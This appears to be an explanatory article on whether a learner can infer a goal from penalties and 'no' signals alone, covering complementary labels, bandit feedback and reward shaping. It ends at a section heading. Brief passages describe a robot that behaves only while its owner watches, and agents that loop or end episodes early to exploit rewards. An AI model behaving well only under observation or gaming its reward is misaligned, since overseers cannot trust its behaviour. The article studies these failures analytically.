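# Learning a Goal from Negative Feedback and Penalties Alone

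## What it means to learn from negative signals alone

A learner learns from negative signals alone when people tell it what it did wrong but not what would have been right. Machines are often in this situation, for example when a factory worker hits the emergency stop on a robot arm, a user presses the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer, or a developer subtracts points from a simulated car for every collision. Each of these people has a goal, but the signal marks only departures from it. The question is whether a learner can work out what it should pursue from such signals alone, or can at best learn to avoid penalties.

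Suppose a household robot must put a cup down in one of eight places: the cupboard, the drying rack, the high shelf, the low shelf, the table, the hook, the windowsill or the top of the stove. Its owner wants the cup on the low shelf but never says so. If the robot chooses any other place, she says "no" and it tries again. If it chooses the low shelf, she says nothing.

In this version the robot can succeed by elimination. Each "no" rules out one place, and after seven only the low shelf remains. This works because the robot has a complete list of the candidates, exactly one is right, and the owner objects to every wrong choice and to nothing else. Most of the subject's difficulty appears when one of these conditions fails.

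### The agent and its loop

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with learning by trial and error. In its terms, the kitchen robot is an *agent*, which observes a situation and chooses an action. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose. Even "with a cup in hand, go to the cupboard" is a policy, and for a language model the policy is the trained model itself. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, action or output, and a *penalty* is a negative reward.

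*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a basic cycle in which the agent observes its state, takes an action, then observes the next state and receives a reward. The agent uses this experience to adjust its policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the aim as maximizing the expected sum of rewards. The cup robot fits this scheme if a "no" counts as −1 and silence as 0. When it puts the cup on the stove, it receives −1 and becomes less likely to do so again.

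The same robotics textbook states that the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". That definition works in a video game where the goal is to score points. In the kitchen, the goal is in the owner's head, and the −1 is only evidence about it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a classification that draws on 141 papers, starts from this gap between signal and goal. In its account, the learner has no access to the true reward function, so it builds an estimate from what people convey and optimises its policy against that estimate. The paper adds that a true reward function might not exist where people judge by taste or inconsistently.

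A robot can therefore use a "no" in two ways. It can treat the −1 as the thing to avoid and adjust its policy directly. Or it can treat the "no" as evidence about what the owner wants, keep a list of candidate goals, and remove those the "no" contradicts. Both robots may end up at the low shelf, but only the one with the list has an explicit answer, right or wrong, to what the owner wants.

A "no" to the cupboard doesn't tell the robot where to go instead, so its next choice depends on its *prior*, which is whatever it favoured before feedback arrived. Suppose that earlier training in other houses has led the robot to give the cupboard a 40% probability, the drying rack 30% and each of the six remaining places 5%. If the owner says "no" to the cupboard and the robot simply rescales what is left, the drying rack rises from 30% to 50%, though nobody has recommended it, and the low shelf rises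 only from 5% to about 8%. With an even prior, each remaining place would have gone from one in eight to one in seven, a small gain in information. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, where they trained language models on mathematics by penalising wrong answers and never rewarding correct ones. The training moved probability towards other answers that the model's prior already favoured.

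### Two terms that mean something else

In control engineering, *negative feedback* is feedback that shrinks an error. When a thermostat set to 20 degrees reads 17, the three-degree difference turns the heating on; as the room warms, the difference shrinks and the heating goes off. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early cybernetics text, describes negative feedback as control by the margin of error between an object and "a relatively specific goal". Its example of a machine with a purpose of its own is a target-seeking torpedo. "Negative" refers to an arithmetic sign and has nothing to do with praise or blame. The signal opposes an overshoot, whereas positive feedback adds to the input, as in some amplifiers.

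Rosenblueth and colleagues also argued that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, since an object needs some signals from the goal to reach it. Their argument concerns steering towards a target that the machine already has, as a torpedo does when it is built to seek ships. It therefore does not rule out the cup robot learning its goal, even though the robot gets no signal from the low shelf until it has put the cup there. An engineer's error signal also carries much more information than a "no". In the kitchen it would be something like "forty centimetres too far to the left", and the robot could work out from it where the cup belongs after a single mistake.

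*Negative reinforcement* is a psychology term that people often misuse. Reinforcement makes a behaviour more frequent, and punishment makes it less frequent. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century*, a review for dog trainers, explains that "positive" means the consequence adds a stimulus and "negative" means it removes one. Negative reinforcement therefore strengthens a behaviour by removing something unpleasant. In an example from Macmillan's *20.1 Skinner’s Experiments*, a psychology textbook, aspirin ends a headache, so people with headaches take it again. The textbook stresses that negative reinforcement is not punishment. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* attributes the confusion to the everyday connotations of the word "negative".

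By these definitions the owner's "no" is a punishment. She would be using negative reinforcement if a buzzer sounded from the moment the robot picked up the cup until it put the cup on the low shelf. In the eight-place kitchen, the buzzer and the "no" give the robot the same information, since each separates the low shelf from the other seven places. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* mentions a debate over whether the distinction between adding and removing a stimulus is worth keeping, and this case helps explain the doubt. Machine-learning authors use "negative reinforcement" differently. Zhu and colleagues use it to mean penalising wrong answers, which psychologists would call punishment.

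### What each signal carries

The Gureckis Lab course text *intro to rl* distinguishes evaluative feedback, which indicates only whether the learner's behaviour was good or bad, from corrective feedback, which indicates what the learner should do. Some signals that people loosely call negative are evaluative, and others are corrective.

| Signal | In the kitchen | What the robot receives | Positive information |
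|---|---|---|---|
| Graded penalty | −1 for the low shelf, −2 for the rack, down to −8 for the stove | A number for how bad each place is | A full ranking |
| Violation flag | "No" | This place is wrong | None directly |
| Stop | The owner halts the arm on its way to the stove | This movement should not continue | Halting beats going on |
| Correction | The owner pushes the arm from the hook towards the shelf | This is wrong and that is better | An alternative, or a direction |
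| Rejected output | "Wrong", or "the worse of these two" | This attempt failed, or lost | None in the first case, a winner in the second |
| General prohibition | "Never put a cup near heat" | A whole class of places is out | None directly |

The graded penalty is the most informative signal in the table, although it sounds the harshest. If we add 9 to every number, the low shelf scores 8, the rack 7 and the stove 1. Every penalty becomes a reward, but the best choice stays the same. In a task that consists of one choice, a graded penalty for every outcome is therefore an ordinary reward function with negative values, and a robot that has tried all eight places can identify the owner's favourite. (Tasks with many steps complicate this, because the robot can sometimes collect less penalty by ending the task early.) A violation flag doesn't rank the wrong places. If seven places draw the same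 "no", the robot can't tell whether the owner finds the drying rack nearly right and the stove dangerous.

A general prohibition, like a flag, only rules things out, but it also covers places the robot has never tried. Metz and colleagues class such rules as descriptive feedback. Their household robot learns to stay off the carpet whenever it is carrying a mop, including on carpets it hasn't seen. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper, bases a whole programme for language models on prohibitions such as "do not fabricate citations", and contrasts the question "what is wrong?" with the usual "which is better?". A prohibition can also reveal something about the owner's reasons. From "never near heat", the robot can learn that heat matters to her, which it can't learn from a bare "no" at the stove.

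*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists emergency stops among the signals that can supplement another kind of feedback but cannot support a reward model on their own. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) interprets a stop to mean that the movement up to that moment is worth at least as much as the whole movement would have been. A stop therefore contains a comparison, but an unhelpful one. The owner who stops the arm on its way to the stove prefers the cup in mid-air to the cup on the stove, but doesn't want it in mid-air either. The 2026 paper also proves that, if the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, comparisons between complete movements leave strictly less doubt about the reward than stops do.

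Corrections are positive signals. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change to what the agent did, where the changed version ranks above the original. A person can supply one by pushing the robot into a better position. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a system for collecting such feedback, can therefore turn a correction into a comparison that the corrected version wins. The winner need not be the best option available. Pushing the robot from the hook towards the high shelf is an improvement, but it still leaves the cup in the wrong place. Similarly, when one output is rejected in a comparison with another, both may be bad. If a rater marks a single answer as wrong, there is no winner to learn from.

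People rarely keep negative signals separate from positive ones when they talk. In Metz and colleagues, one remark to the household robot is "You should not fold shirts, they go directly to the coathanger". The remark prohibits folding but also includes the correct action. An experiment that claims to use negative signals alone has to leave out such corrections.

### Behaviour, boundary and goal

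From this feedback, the robot can learn acceptable behaviour, meaning a policy that draws no objection. It can also learn the boundary of what is forbidden, meaning which places are off limits and which are not, including places it has no plans to use. Or it can learn the goal itself. These lead to different behaviour as soon as the kitchen becomes slightly less tidy.

Suppose the owner still prefers the low shelf but objects only to the stove, the windowsill and the hook. The robot that leans towards cupboards goes to the cupboard every day for a year and never receives a "no". Its behaviour is always acceptable, but it has not learned where the boundary lies between acceptable and unacceptable places, or which place the owner would like best. Another robot tries all eight places and receives three noes. If it can rely on her to object to every unacceptable place, it now knows the exact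 boundary, but it still has no basis for choosing among the other five places. Knowing the goal does not always reveal the boundary either, because a robot with the full ranking of the eight places would not know at which rank the owner starts to object.

For some purposes, learning the boundary is enough. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) presents a method for a robot's controller to learn a safety constraint from people who indicate a direction of change. Each piece of feedback rules out some of the possible constraints. The method needs no more than a guaranteed maximum amount of feedback, and it can detect when the true constraint was never among its candidates. The feedback is a kind of correction and carries more information than a "no", but the controller uses it only to learn where not to go.

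Cheng makes a bolder claim for boundaries, arguing that as prohibitions accumulate, the space of permitted answers shrinks until any answer inside it is "approximately acceptable". In the kitchen example, the prohibitions might leave the robot five tolerated places, or two. The robot would then behave acceptably in Cheng's approximate sense, but it still would not know which of those places the owner prefers. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions. Philosophers have long disputed whether knowing everything that is wrong would amount to knowing what is right.

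Even in the original kitchen, where only one place is right, the robot can find the low shelf without learning why the owner wants the cups there. She may want them where her child can reach them, close to the sink, or out of sight of visitors. Each of these goals fits every "no" she has spoken, and each recommends the low shelf. Identifying a goal means narrowing the candidates to one, or to a set whose members all recommend the same behaviour, so the robot has identified the goal within this kitchen. If the family moves to a house where the shelf within the child's reach is far from the sink, these goals no longer all recommend the same shelf, and the robot cannot tell from the earlier feedback which goal to follow.

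The goal of putting the cup wherever nobody says "no" also fits all the evidence. The owner's objections cannot rule it out, because it excludes every place she objects to. A robot with this goal would use the low shelf while she was in the room, but once she had gone out, it would leave the cup on the stove if the stove were nearest. Macmillan's *Module 22 Review* lists a similar side effect of punishment in people, whose unwanted behaviour comes back when the punisher is not present.

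## How much a "no" tells the learner

In information theory, bits measure how much each "no" shrinks the robot's list of candidate goals. If all candidates are equally likely and a message cuts their number from N to M, the message carries log₂(N/M) bits, so one bit halves the list. With eight equally likely places for the cup, the robot needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits to identify the right one. A "no" to the stove leaves seven places and carries log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. In a house with 1,000 possible places, the robot would need almost 10 bits, and the first "no" would carry about 0.0014 bits.

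Later noes give the robot more information because fewer places remain. When two places are left, a "no" to one of them gives it one bit, and the seven noes in the small kitchen give exactly 3 bits in total. In the 1,000-place house the improvement comes very late, and after 500 noes the robot has gained only one bit in total.

How much information the learner gets depends more on what it asks than on whether the answer is "yes" or "no". If the robot could ask "is it one of these four places?", either answer would leave four candidates, so a "no" would give as much information as a "yes". By halving the candidates each time, the robot could find one place in eight with three questions, and one in 1,000 with ten. A "no" to the stove gives little information because the robot already put the odds against the stove at seven to one. In general, a "no" to an option with probability p gives −log₂(1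 − p) bits. The robot that began with 40% on the cupboard gets 0.74 bits from a "no" there, nearly four times what the robot with no initial preference gets.

| Equally likely candidates | Bits needed | Bits in the first "no" to a single candidate | Noes needed, one candidate at a time (worst case) | Halving questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.19 | 7 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 999 | 10 |
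| 1,048,576 | 20 | 0.0000014 | 1,048,575 | 20 |

A robot that can only put a cup down and wait must use the slow method. To learn faster, it needs a way to ask about groups, an owner who volunteers general prohibitions, or many noes whose pattern it can analyse.

### Labels that are always wrong

Classifiers can learn surprisingly well from negative labels alone. In *Learning from Complementary Labels*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on labels that each name a class the item does not belong to. An image of a handwritten 7, for example, might be labelled "not a 3". They wanted labels that were easier to collect, since picking the right class from a long list is laborious and picking a wrong one is easy. With two classes, such a label is as informative as an ordinary one, because "not class 1" means class 2, but with ten classes it carries only about 0.15 bits of information.

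The learner makes up for this with numbers, provided that the teacher picks the wrong class evenly at random. Let p(y|x) be the probability that an item with appearance x belongs to class y, and let q(y|x) be the frequency with which the teacher names y as wrong for such items. She can name y only when the true class is something else, which happens with probability 1 − p(y|x). In those cases she chooses evenly among K − 1 wrong classes, so she names y one time in K − 1. This gives

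q(y|x) = (1 − p(y|x)) / (K − 1),

and therefore

p(y|x) = 1 − (K − 1) × q(y|x).

If the teacher names four classes as wrong with frequencies 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the probability that the first class is right is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the probability for each of the others is 1 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1. The learner can work out all four probabilities from how often the teacher calls each class wrong, without ever being told a right answer.

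Ishida and colleagues avoided counting frequencies for each image, since real images rarely repeat. They proved that, for certain loss functions (rules for scoring a classifier's errors), the expected loss on ordinary labels equals K − 1 times the expected loss on complementary labels, plus a constant. A classifier that does well on complementary labels therefore also does well on ordinary ones. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018) removed the restriction on loss functions. It also noted that developers can use the estimated ordinary-label loss to tune training and decide when to stop, again without any correct labels.

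The factor K − 1 also multiplies sampling noise. With ten classes, an error of 0.01 in a frequency becomes an error of 0.09 in a probability. Ishida and colleagues showed that the excess error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, which is the best possible rate without stronger assumptions, but their bound grows at least with the square of the number of classes. They tested the method on handwritten digits, using a simple linear classifier and 500 training images per class. Accuracy was about 95% with three digits and between 56% and 59% with all ten, where guessing would have scored 10%. Some of that drop would occur under any labelling, because ten digits are harder to tell apart than three.

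The method fails if the teacher has a bias that the learner doesn't know about. Suppose that class 1 has probability 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, as before, but the teacher names class 1 whenever it is wrong. When class 1 is right, she names class 2 one time in seven, and classes 3 and 4 three times in seven each. The frequencies are then 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. A learner that assumes an even-handed teacher computes probabilities of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and confidently picks class 2. It can't detect the bias from these frequencies, because an even-handed teacher would produce the same ones if class 2 had probability 0.7, and more labels would only make it more confident.

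A bias does less harm if the learner knows it. It can be written as a matrix that gives, for each true class, how often the teacher names each wrong one. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) describes the standard assumption that this matrix is invertible, which lets the learner undo the bias. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (2019) mentions earlier work that estimates the matrix when the teacher favours some wrong classes over others. The estimate needs more than the frequencies for one kind of item, because the even-handed teacher produces the same frequencies for class 2 as the biased teacher does for class 1.

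It may be simpler to take the choice away from the teacher. Ishida and colleagues suggested that a computer pick a class at random and ask a crowdworker whether the item belongs to it. A worker who answers honestly then has no influence over which wrong class comes up. Sometimes the answer is "yes", which the learner can use as an ordinary label.

### The cost of hearing only "wrong"

Complementary labels arrive in a batch, and having many of them does no harm. For the kitchen robot, each "no" follows a mistake, so more noes mean more damage. Theorists study this kind of problem as *online classification*, in which items arrive one at a time and the learner predicts a label for each, then receives feedback. With full information, the feedback is the correct label. With *bandit feedback*, a term that comes from slot machines, the learner finds out only whether its prediction was right. *The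 price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) gives the example of an advertiser who picks a commercial for each visitor and sees only whether the visitor clicks.

Suppose the robot must put away ten kinds of object, each of which belongs in one of the eight places, and knowing where one kind goes doesn't help it guess where another goes. If the owner points to the right place after each mistake, the robot makes at most 10 mistakes. If she only says "no", it can make 7 per kind, or 70 in all. In general, the maximum is k − 1 times as high with only "no", where k is the number of labels (here, the eight places). A robot that hears only "no" and tries the places in random order would average half the maximum, or 35 mistakes.

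Daniely and Halbertal proved that, for any set of candidate rules, a learner with bandit feedback makes at most 8k ln k times as many mistakes as one with full information. For some sets of rules, it makes at least (k − 1)/2 times as many. For k = 8 the two bounds are about 133 and 3.5, so the theorem is much more useful for describing how the worst-case ratio grows with k than for predicting the ratio in a particular case.

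Their proof constructs a learner that keeps a collection of sets of candidate rules and measures the capacity of the whole collection. The learner predicts the label whose rejection would reduce the capacity most. Each mistake then removes at least a fraction 1/(2k) of the capacity. Because the correct rule always stays somewhere in the collection, the capacity never falls below 1, so the mistakes must eventually stop. The learner changes nothing after a correct prediction, so it learns only from each "no", even though its setting also supplies an implicit "yes".

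The guarantee holds only if some rule in the set is perfect and the list of labels is fixed and finite. An adversary can choose the sequence of items, as long as it settles the correct answer before the learner predicts. The bounds also don't account for computing time, and the algorithm may be impractically slow for a large set of rules.

The logarithm in the upper bound turned out to be necessary. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) credits Auer and Long with an upper bound of the same form in 1999. Long claimed in 2020 that, for some sets of rules, the number of mistakes with bandit feedback approaches k log k times the number with full information as k, the number of labels, grows. Geneson (2021), in *A note on the price of bandit feedback for mistake-bounded online learning*, found a false lemma in Long's proof and repaired the proof with a new one. With 1,000 labels,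 k log k is about 6,900.

Counting bits suggests why a learner may need more than k − 1 noes to replace each correction. In the ten-object kitchen, the same cup keeps coming back, so the noes about it accumulate and become more informative. When one rule covers many items, the learner may face a new item every time, and each "no" may again remove only about 1/k of the remaining rules, which provides roughly 1.44/k bits. If there are kᴹ rules, the learner needs M log₂ k bits, and so about M × k log k noes. A teacher who gave the correct label each time could convey log₂ k bits per correction, so about M corrections would be enough.

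If no rule in the set is perfect, theorists count only the mistakes beyond those of the best rule. Daniely and Halbertal found that the ratio then grows only with the square root of k, up to logarithmic factors. The smaller ratio doesn't make the problem easier, because the learner with full information also does worse here. Its extra mistakes can keep growing with the square root of the number of rounds. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) adds that the matching lower bounds apply only if an item can have many correct labels, on the order of k, and analyzes items with a single correct label separately. The bounds could therefore apply to a house where half the places would do for a cup, but not to one with a single right place.

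### Which rules wrong examples can teach

The capacity argument works for any set of rules but may take impractically long to compute. *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, by Kearns, Li and colleagues, surveys what a learner can do in a reasonable time. The items are lists of yes/no attributes, and a rule accepts some lists and rejects the rest. Under a definition by Leslie Valiant, one of the survey's authors, the learner must find, with high probability, a rule that rarely errs on future examples, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Errors must be rare separately on items that the true rule accepts and on items that it rejects. Otherwise, a learner that receives only noes could succeed by rejecting everything.

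Some rules pass this test on negative examples alone. Say the owner lets an object stay on the table if it meets at least one of several short conditions, such as "flat" or "dry and light". She rejects an object only if it fails all of them, so any condition that a rejected object meets can't be one of hers. The learner starts with every possible short condition and, after each rejection, deletes the ones that object meets. With 20 attributes and conditions that involve at most two of them, there are 800 possible conditions and any object meets 210, so the first "no" removes more than a quarter of the list.

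Logicians call such a rule a k-DNF, where k is the maximum length of a condition. Kearns and colleagues derive the result as the mirror image of a theorem of Valiant's about learning from positive examples alone. The learner's list always contains the owner's true conditions, so it never rejects an object she would accept, but it may wrongly accept kinds of object it has not yet seen her reject.

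Negative examples reveal less about a conjunction, a rule whose conditions must all hold. The survey's example is a rule for recognising lions as large mammals with claws and four legs. The learner can pick this up quickly from positive examples, because seeing one lion without a mane rules out "has a mane" as a requirement. A non-lion fails at least one requirement, but the learner can't tell which. Kearns and colleagues report a proof that no efficient algorithm can learn conjunctions from negative examples alone.

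A machine with 20 two-position switches that works only when every switch is in its correct position has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings, and only one is right. A "no" rules out a single setting, which provides about 0.0000014 bits of the 20 needed. Adding one more switch doubles the number of possible settings. Elimination would still find the right setting eventually, so the obstacle is the time it takes.

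Other signals would give the learner much more information about the same machine. A single "yes" reveals all 20 positions. If a graded penalty counts the wrong switches, the learner can flip them one by one and see whether the count falls, which takes at most 21 tries. Even a bare "no" is much more informative if the learner knows that the rejected setting had exactly one switch wrong. Only 20 candidates then remain, so that "no" carries almost 16 bits. Wrong answers that are nearly right may help language models for a related reason. Negative examples can also help a learner identify conjunctions when combined with positive ones. Kearns and colleagues cite a method that uses both kinds, and for short conjunctions the number of examples it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes.

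### Converging without knowing it

Valiant's definition limits the learner's time, but an older model, which E. Mark Gold proposed in 1967 for language learning, does not. As Kearns and colleagues describe it, the learner sees an endless stream of data and may change its hypothesis any number of times. It succeeds if from some point on it keeps a correct hypothesis, and it does not have to detect when it has reached that point.

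Gold's model can be applied to negative data if the stream contains only wrong answers and every wrong answer eventually appears. Suppose a house has infinitely many numbered places, and only one is right. The robot always guesses the lowest number that the owner hasn't yet ruled out. If the right place is number 500, she will eventually rule out every lower number. From then on the robot will always guess 500, because she never rules it out, but it will never have proof that 500 is right. This method works because the robot has an order in which to try the places and unlimited time, even though the task looks impossible when counted in bits, since each "no" still leaves infinitely many candidates.

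The trick fails for other collections of goals. Suppose the owner forbids either some finite set of places or every place there is. The robot hears "no" to places 1, 2, 3 and so on. If at some point it concludes that everything is forbidden, it may be wrong, because the owner may forbid only the places she has named so far and keep repeating them. If it never concludes that, it fails when she does forbid everything. Swapping "in" and "out" turns Gold's best-known argument, which concerns positive examples, into this one. The robot in both houses also assumes that the owner will eventually name every wrong place, so it treats her continued silence about a place as evidence that the place is allowed. That assumption holds only for some owners.

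### Switching strategy at each "no"

All the learners so far keep a list of possible answers. A learner can instead keep a list of actions to try and move to the next one whenever it gets a negative signal. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, analysed this procedure for computers that have to cooperate without a common language. In their standard example, a computer has to print an image without information about which format the printer accepts. It tries a format, checks the printout, and tries another format if the printout is bad.

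They model the situation with a *user* (the computer), a *server* (the printer) and an environment that includes a referee, which determines whether the goal has been achieved. The user need not have access to that verdict, but it has a *sensing function*, which turns whatever it can observe into a positive or negative signal. In the kitchen, the owner's "no" could play this role.

The main theorem states that, under certain conditions, a user who works through all possible strategies and drops each one when the signal turns negative will achieve the goal with any server in a given class. The sensing must be *safe*, so that a lack of progress always leads eventually to a negative signal. It must also be *viable*, so that for each server at least one strategy achieves the goal and gets positive signals throughout. The user's enumeration must include that strategy. The goal must also be *forgiving*,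 so that early mistakes don't rule out later success. In the main version of the theory, the interaction goes on forever, and the user succeeds if it fails only a finite number of times. The theorem doesn't cover tasks where a mistake can be irreversible, such as when a robot drops its owner's only cup while searching for the right shelf.

Each of these conditions can fail in an ordinary house. If the owner is out, her silence about the stove makes the sensing unsafe, and the robot will stay with the stove. If she tolerates five places but prefers the low shelf, the robot stops at whichever of the five it tries first. If she once says "no" to the low shelf by mistake, a robot that never retries a rejected strategy has permanently ruled out the right answer. Juba and Vempala's formal definitions in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning* allow for such errors.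 A good strategy can draw negative signals for a limited number of rounds before its signals turn positive, since it may first have to recover from the effects of earlier strategies.

The number of failures before success depends on the right strategy's position in the list. The user has no failures if the first strategy is right, but may fail about a million times if the right one is in position one million. Goldreich and colleagues therefore advise the user to begin with the strategies it thinks most likely, so here too success depends heavily on the prior. They also prove that for a natural class of servers no universal method can do much better. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* calls this the "enumeration bottleneck".

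Passwords show why the bottleneck is hard to avoid. Juba and Vempala note that when a server helps only users who send the right password, the number of errors users must make grows exponentially with the password's length. A password is a conjunction because every character has to be right, and a refusal doesn't show which ones were wrong. Finding a password of 20 binary characters is therefore the same problem as the machine with 20 switches.

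Juba and Vempala found a way around the problem for simpler goals, in which each round is a separate attempt and the signal is reliable and immediate. They proved that designing a universal user for these goals amounts to designing an online learner that makes a limited number of mistakes. If the learner makes at most m mistakes, the user makes at most m + 1 errors. An efficient method for learning a simple kind of rule, such as a weighted vote with a threshold, therefore becomes an efficient way to find a working strategy. Their translation uses learners that, like Daniely and Halbertal's algorithm, change only after negative feedback. They argue that users will need more than good-or-bad feedback for more complicated strategies.

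The user in these constructions doesn't have to work out what the goal is. Juba and Vempala give it only the signals, and the goal enters only through the behaviour that keeps those signals positive. The user also doesn't have to find the strategy that the theorem assumes exists. If it sends a different message and the signal stays positive, it carries on, and the proof still holds. *Compatible Beliefs* describes the user in the original theory as learning the server's language "in a functional sense". The computer ends up with a format that prints, and a robot of this kind would end up putting the cup on the low shelf without any hypothesis about what the owner wants.

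## Penalties in reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning agents also work without a hypothesis about what their owner wants. If every reward is zero or negative, the best they can do is lose as little as possible. Whether this differs from pursuing a goal depends mostly on whether the agent can end the task.

### Tasks that never end

To compare policies in an endless task, theorists *discount* later rewards. They choose a number γ between 0 and 1, multiply the reward one step ahead by γ, the reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. The *value* of a policy is the expected sum

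V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Without discounting, many of these sums would be infinite. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Suppose the designer subtracts a constant c from every reward. Each policy loses c at the first step, γc at the second and γ²c at the third, or c/(1 − γ) in total. The loss is the same whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. For example, if the rewards are 0 and 1, with c = 1 and γ = 0.9, they become −1 and 0, and every value falls by 10. A policy that earned 1 at every step drops from 10 to 0, and a policy that earned nothing drops from 0 to −10. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) give the general rule in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. Multiplying every reward by a positive number k and then adding b multiplies each value by k and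 shifts it by b/(1 − γ), without changing which policy is best.

In an endless task, the sign of a reward doesn't affect which behavior is best. A designer can turn any reward function with an upper limit into an equivalent one that consists only of penalties by subtracting the limit from every reward. An owner who scolds and an owner who praises could train a robot to behave the same way, as long as the differences in reward between outcomes are the same.

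A signal that only flags violations does not preserve the distances between the original rewards, so the penalties have to be graded unless those rewards had only two levels. In that case, the values −1 and 0 serve as both graded penalties and violation flags.

### Tasks that the agent can end

Many tasks come in *episodes*, such as a game or a trip across a room. When an episode ends, the agent receives nothing more, which is the same as receiving 0 forever. A designer who subtracts c from the reward at every step usually doesn't subtract it from those later zeros. Without discounting, the total reward for an episode of T steps then falls by c × T, and the agent can reduce this loss by ending the episode sooner.

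Suppose a robot has to reach a target 10 steps away and loses 1 point for each step. A pit 2 steps away in another direction ends the episode and deducts a further 5 points. The robot loses 10 points in total if it walks to the target and 7 if it jumps into the pit, so it jumps.

| Reward per step | Pit | Total at the target | Total in the pit | Total after wandering for 1,000 steps | Best choice |
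|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | −10 | −7 | −1,000 | Pit |
| −1 | −9 | −10 | −11 | −1,000 | Target |
| +1 | −5 | +10 | −3 | +1,000 | Wandering |

Raising the pit's penalty to 9 solves the problem from this starting point, but from a starting point 30 steps from the target, the penalty would have to be more than 28. The third row shows what happens if the designer instead adds 2 to the reward for every step. The robot then avoids both the pit and the target, because it earns a point for every step it delays finishing.

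Discounting limits how large the pit's penalty needs to be. With γ = 0.9, wandering forever at −1 a step gives a discounted return of −10, so an agent never does better by entering a pit with a penalty above 10, however far away the target is. This 10 is the c/(1 − γ) from the shift result, the largest penalty an agent can avoid by ending the episode.

The step penalty resembles the buzzer that sounds until the robot has put the cup down. Ending the episode stops the penalty, which in psychologists' terms reinforces whatever ended the episode, so the robot learns to jump into the pit in the same way as it would learn to walk to the target. Designers often want a step penalty because it makes the agent hurry, but the agent hurries only because each step after the episode ends counts as zero. If the designer subtracted 1 point for each of those steps too, every policy would lose the same 10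 points, and the robot would have no reason to prefer a short route.

### Imitators that loop or quit

The pit is an invented example, but *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) documents the same two faults in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert without access to the expert's reward function. In the methods it studies, a second network, the *discriminator*, gives each move a score D between 0 and 1, which is high if the move looks like the expert's. The agent's reward is a function of D, commonly either −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative. Both rewards go up as the agent's moves become more like the expert's, but they can teach different behavior.

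Kostrikov and colleagues use a world with three states to show how positive rewards can favor a detour over the expert's route. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. With the positive formula and the best possible discriminator, the move from 1 to 2 earns about 0.30, the final move about 0.48 and the move back nothing. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.77 and the detour 1.06, because the detour collects the first reward twice. For the expert's route to win, the first move would have to earn less than about 2% of what the final one earns. Kostrikov and colleagues note that the literature on reward design had already described such looping in 1999.

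They also found the fault in tests with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to reach one of three blocks as fast as possible, or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied the demonstrations. An agent with the always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

The same reward looks much better than it should on a task that is mostly about surviving. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop along without falling over. Kostrikov and colleagues gave the agent an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every move, so the agent received a constant positive reward and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's recorded moves. Because a fall ends the episode in Hopper, a constant reward for surviving conveyed a good part of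 the goal.

The always-negative reward has the opposite effect. Every step brings a penalty, so an agent does better by finishing early, even in tasks where that means falling over. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two faults *survival bias* and *termination bias*, and argues that reward functions that can be either positive or negative avoid both.

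Kostrikov and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this is enough. One popular method uses a reward that can take either sign, log D − log(1 − D). Early in training, the agent performs poorly and the discriminator easily tells it from the expert, so nearly all its rewards are negative, and agents commonly learn to end the episode rather than imitate the expert. An agent might recover as its moves improve and its rewards rise. But whether it gains by continuing still depends on how the reward for an average step compares with the arbitrary zero it gets once the episode ends.

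Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning the reward that follows the end of an episode, instead of leaving it at zero. They add an artificial state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and have the discriminator score it like any other state. If r(end) is the learned reward there, ending the episode adds γ × r(end)/(1 − γ) to the last reward. This makes reaching the goal attractive if the expert's recordings end there, and falling unattractive if the expert never falls. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks from the human demonstrations. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) also traces both biases to the implicit zero reward, but notes that the method turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires developers to add the extra state to each environment.

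### How penalties make an agent explore

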